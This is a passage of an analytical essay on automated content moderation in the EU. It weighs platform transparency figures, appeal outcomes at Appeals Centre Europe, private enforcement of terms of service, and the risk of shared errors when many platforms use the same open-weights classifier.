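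AI explains only part of the cuts in moderation staff. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the two companies are turning to AI but also moving some of the work elsewhere. Not every platform is cutting moderators. Between 2023 and late 2025, TikTok went from 27 Danish-speaking moderators to 11, while Snapchat went from 15 to 56. Gaps in language coverage also predate the cuts. When TikTok had 6,354 moderators, none was dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

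TikTok removed about 98 million items without human review in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of all its removals. Later checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions from the previous six months. If the same rate applied, about 2.3 million of the 98 million removals were wrong, and identifying them would require reviewing the removed items.

Having people review all 98 million items is more feasible than it sounds. At 30 seconds each, it would take about 815,000 hours, or half a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. TikTok's moderator count fell by more than twice that number, 2,616. There are good reasons not to spend money on this, since much of the material is probably obvious spam and some of it would distress reviewers. But TikTok is choosing its current level of human review, because it could afford more.

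### What complaints correct

The third step of the argument assumes that appeals lag behind decisions, but Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) suggests otherwise, at least for complaints to the platform itself. Its EU figures for the first half of 2025 follow.

| What Instagram removed | Number | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts and other unpaid content | 14.3 million | 10 | 37 |
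| Nudity and sexual activity | 1.7 million | 21 | 59 |
| Hateful conduct | 1.4 million | 15 | 16 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.8 million | 13 | 19 |
| Spam | 6.8 million | 4 | 22 |
| Whole accounts | 43.7 million | 27 | 39 |

Users can appeal for free, so appeals can rise with removals. TikTok (2025) reported that appeals grew where enforcement grew, while success rates stayed broadly stable. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals across all platforms in two years, and 30% of them succeeded.

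Facebook and Instagram decided complaints in a median of 0.9 hours. That is quick enough to help somebody whose business depends on an account, but it doesn't show whether the human reviewers the DSA requires did more than glance at each case.

Outsiders cannot tell whether companies are correcting a smaller share of their moderation mistakes, because nobody knows how many mistakes they make. Instagram's figures are hard to reconcile. It restored about 559,000 posts after complaints, or 3.9% of those it removed. For the following six months it reported a precision of 97%. At that precision, the earlier removals would have included about 430,000 mistakes, fewer than Instagram had already reversed. Its classifiers may have improved in between, it may have restored posts that did break the rules, or it may be undercounting its mistakes.

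### Outside review reaches few people

A user who loses a complaint can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, and made about 10,300 decisions.

| Decision | Number | Share |
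|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user, without seeing the content | 7,378 | 72% |

If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre decides for the user by default. Nobody independent has examined the case, and the platform doesn't have to act on the decision. The formal procedure may therefore change nothing even when the user wins, which is very close to what the pessimists predict.

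People who lose whole accounts have the least access to outside review. The Centre received about 14,000 requests to review suspensions after it began accepting them in June 2025, and by the end of March 2026 it had reviewed fewer than 150. Instagram alone turned down roughly 7.3 million complaints about closed accounts in the first half of 2025. Many of those accounts were probably fake, but outside review still reached only a tiny fraction of the people who might have wanted it.

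Where the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users and campaign groups choose which cases to bring, so this isn't an error rate for moderation in general. The Centre disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up, so wrongful removals are only part of the problem.

After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 by the time of its report and found that Meta should have removed all of them, including several that were still online.

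Outside review can grow quickly. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. The main obstacle is that platforms often withhold the content or ignore the decision. The Centre lacks the power to force corrections, which is necessary for accountability.

Platforms' paperwork looks less complete than the fifth step of the argument implies. The Danish centre found that eight platforms had filed about 240 million decisions under vague "other" categories in six months, including 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's. It notes researchers' warnings of "transparency washing", in which reports make a company look more open than it is.

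### What users gain from cheap classifiers

A fast classifier helps the person a post harms. People reviewed all of the notices of illegal content that Instagram users submitted, and Instagram took a median of 29 hours to act on them. If the man in the scarf reported the threat against him on Friday morning, he might get an answer on Saturday afternoon, after the match he was warned about had started. A classifier could hide the post within seconds and leave the final decision to a moderator.

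TikTok reports that 96.3% of the rule-breaking content it removed came down before any user reported it, according to Social Media Today. The figure excludes content TikTok missed, but it means that many people never had to see or report the abuse.

Classifiers can also apply rules more consistently than people. Two moderators may disagree about the same post, while Shieldstral gives it almost the same score every time. But a consistent classifier can still treat some groups worse than others. Instagram later reversed 22.1% of its automatic removals of Danish-language content in the first half of 2025, compared with 6.1% for Spanish.

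Better models could also weaken the second step of the pessimistic argument. Meta says that in early tests its newer AI systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes (MediaPost, *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*). If its error rate fell by 60%, a platform could make two and a half times as many decisions with the same number of mistakes. The results cover one kind of content and come from Meta, which plans to rely less on outside moderators. Meta says people will still handle the most serious decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts.

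The optimists' best idea is to use cheap models to look for mistakes. Suppose a forum removes 1,000 posts a month, 100 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the members whose posts were wrongly removed complains. Complaints can then correct at most 10 mistakes. If a second model rechecked all 1,000 removals and flagged 150, including 60 of the wrongful ones, a moderator could correct up to 60 mistakes by reading 150 posts. These numbers are invented, but rechecking does have this advantage, because it helps members who don't know how to complain or have given up.

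The same model could sort complaints so that a moderator reads the most doubtful removals first. The forum would still have to read some of the others, or it would miss mistakes that the model had not rated as doubtful.

### Single cases and whole systems

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek argues that policymakers put too much faith in individual appeals and imagine moderation as a kind of court that judges posts one at a time and corrects its errors on appeal. In Douek's view, platforms make their most important choices earlier, when they design their tools, set priorities and decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept. Douek therefore wants regulation to address those choices, for example by requiring platforms to separate the staff who enforce rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying.

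The Instagram figures support Douek on one point. Users complained about 21% of removals for nudity but only 4% of those for spam, so a platform that learned about its mistakes only from complaints would know far more about its nudity classifier than its spam classifier. Reviewing a random sample of all removals would measure mistakes more reliably.

But individual cases matter to the people involved, and they can also expose a faulty system. Three civil-society groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium took more than 1,000 cases of suspected hate speech to Appeals Centre Europe, partly to collect evidence of wider problems. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 68% of the cases it reviewed (84% for the Slovak group), which no platform's published accuracy figures would have shown. It passed examples to the European Commission for a report on systemic risks.

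Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach argue in *Algorithmic content moderation* that even a system that works well can make moderation harder to understand and hide that decisions about speech are political. On our forum, choosing between a threshold of 0.8 and one of 0.9 is a judgment about whose interests come first, even though it looks like a technical setting. Members could reasonably expect a say in it.

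This objection applies to both cheap and expensive systems, but it is easier to miss when the system is cheap. A forum would probably discuss what to remove if it had to hire three moderators, but it may install a free classifier and keep the default threshold without that discussion.

### When companies' rules replace the law

Civil-liberties groups have long objected to what they call private enforcement, where companies decide what people may say without a court. In *Side-stepping rights* (2018), the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that platforms' terms often forbid speech that international human rights law protects. It also objects when governments press companies to remove content under those terms, because they can then get a post taken down without showing that it is illegal.

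Platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU on their own terms of service in the first half of 2025. Of the eight platforms Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Snapchat systematically recorded when content it removed under its terms was also illegal, which it did for 28.9% of such actions.

Independent appeals don't fully answer the objection. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, with some reference to human rights, and doesn't take cases about illegal content. If the football forum banned all criticism of referees, a reviewer applying the forum's rules would have to agree that "The referee ruined the final" should come down, even though the member's real complaint would be about the rule.

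Platforms can fairly reply that a children's game or a support group needs stricter rules than the criminal law, and that members can usually go elsewhere. That is much less true of a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The DSA takes account of this by requiring platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their terms, though it lets them write those terms themselves.

Cheap policy-following classifiers could make private enforcement more common. When enforcing a rule meant training moderators, a platform had a reason to keep its list of rules short. Now it can add a rule to a prompt and apply it to every post the same day. Lawmakers may also find it easier to demand more removals if they believe compliance costs nothing.

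### Low price or open weights?

Most of these effects come from the low price and would exist without open weights. OpenAI's hosted moderation service is free, and the operators of a forum using it would be just as tempted to remove more and review less. TikTok cut its moderators when most of its removals already went through its own systems, so it didn't need an open-weights classifier to do so.

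Open weights mainly make a classifier easier for outsiders to check and its misuse harder to stop. A vendor can cut off a customer that uses its service to silence critics, but Mistral can't withdraw a copy of Shieldstral from a company that gives it the rule "Does this post criticise our management?"

Open weights could also lead many platforms to use the same model. A popular hosted service carries this risk too, as Perspective did, but a good free model that runs on one graphics card could spread further.

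### One mistake on five platforms

Imagine that a million people each publish one harmless post on five platforms, and that every platform wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts. If the platforms' errors are independent, the chance that a person loses the post on at least one platform is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

and the chance of losing it on all five is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five use the same model with the same rule and threshold, they make the same mistakes, and both chances are 2%. The last column below assumes that the platforms give identical results for half of the posts and independent results for the rest.

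| Out of a million people | Independent errors | Identical errors | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the post somewhere | 96,000 | 20,000 | 58,000 |
| Lose it on all five platforms | Almost certainly none | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Total wrongful removals | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The total number of errors is the same in each case, and identical errors affect fewer people. But those 20,000 people have nowhere left to post. They also won't be a random selection, because a model's mistakes tend to be concentrated in particular dialects, slang and subjects. Someone who writes in one of those dialects every day could lose post after post on every platform.

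Shared errors also make complaints harder to win. If one platform removes a post that four others keep, the member has some evidence that the removal was wrong. If all five remove it, a reviewer may take their agreement as confirmation, even though it adds no evidence when they all use the same model.

A fault in a hosted model can affect every platform that uses it, but the model's owner can also fix it for all of them at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. Platforms with their own frozen copies of a model wouldn't suffer a sudden fault like this. But if researchers found a bias in Shieldstral, each platform would have to install the correction itself, and some never would.

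Different policies reduce the overlap in errors only when the errors concern the rule. Two forums with different rules on warnings will often reach different results on the post about the man in the scarf. But if the model doesn't recognize a Sicilian word as a friendly insult, it may misclassify the post under both policies.

Retraining can help more if platforms use different data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems failed the same people more consistently when they shared training data. When systems shared only an underlying model, the result depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Five forums that each retrained Shieldstral on their own moderators' decisions might therefore make fairly different mistakes. If they all bought the same set of labelled posts and retrained on it, their mistakes would probably be more similar.

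Platforms can measure the overlap in errors by running two versions on, for example, 10,000 posts that people have judged harmless. If each version wrongly flags 2%, or 200 posts, and their errors are independent, they should both flag about four posts. If they both flag 120, they share most of their mistakes, and a member who moves from one platform to the other will often encounter the same mistake again.

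For the same reason, a forum that uses Shieldstral would do better to recheck its removals with another developer's model than with a retrained copy of Shieldstral. It would also do well to have a human moderator read some of the removals on which both models agree.
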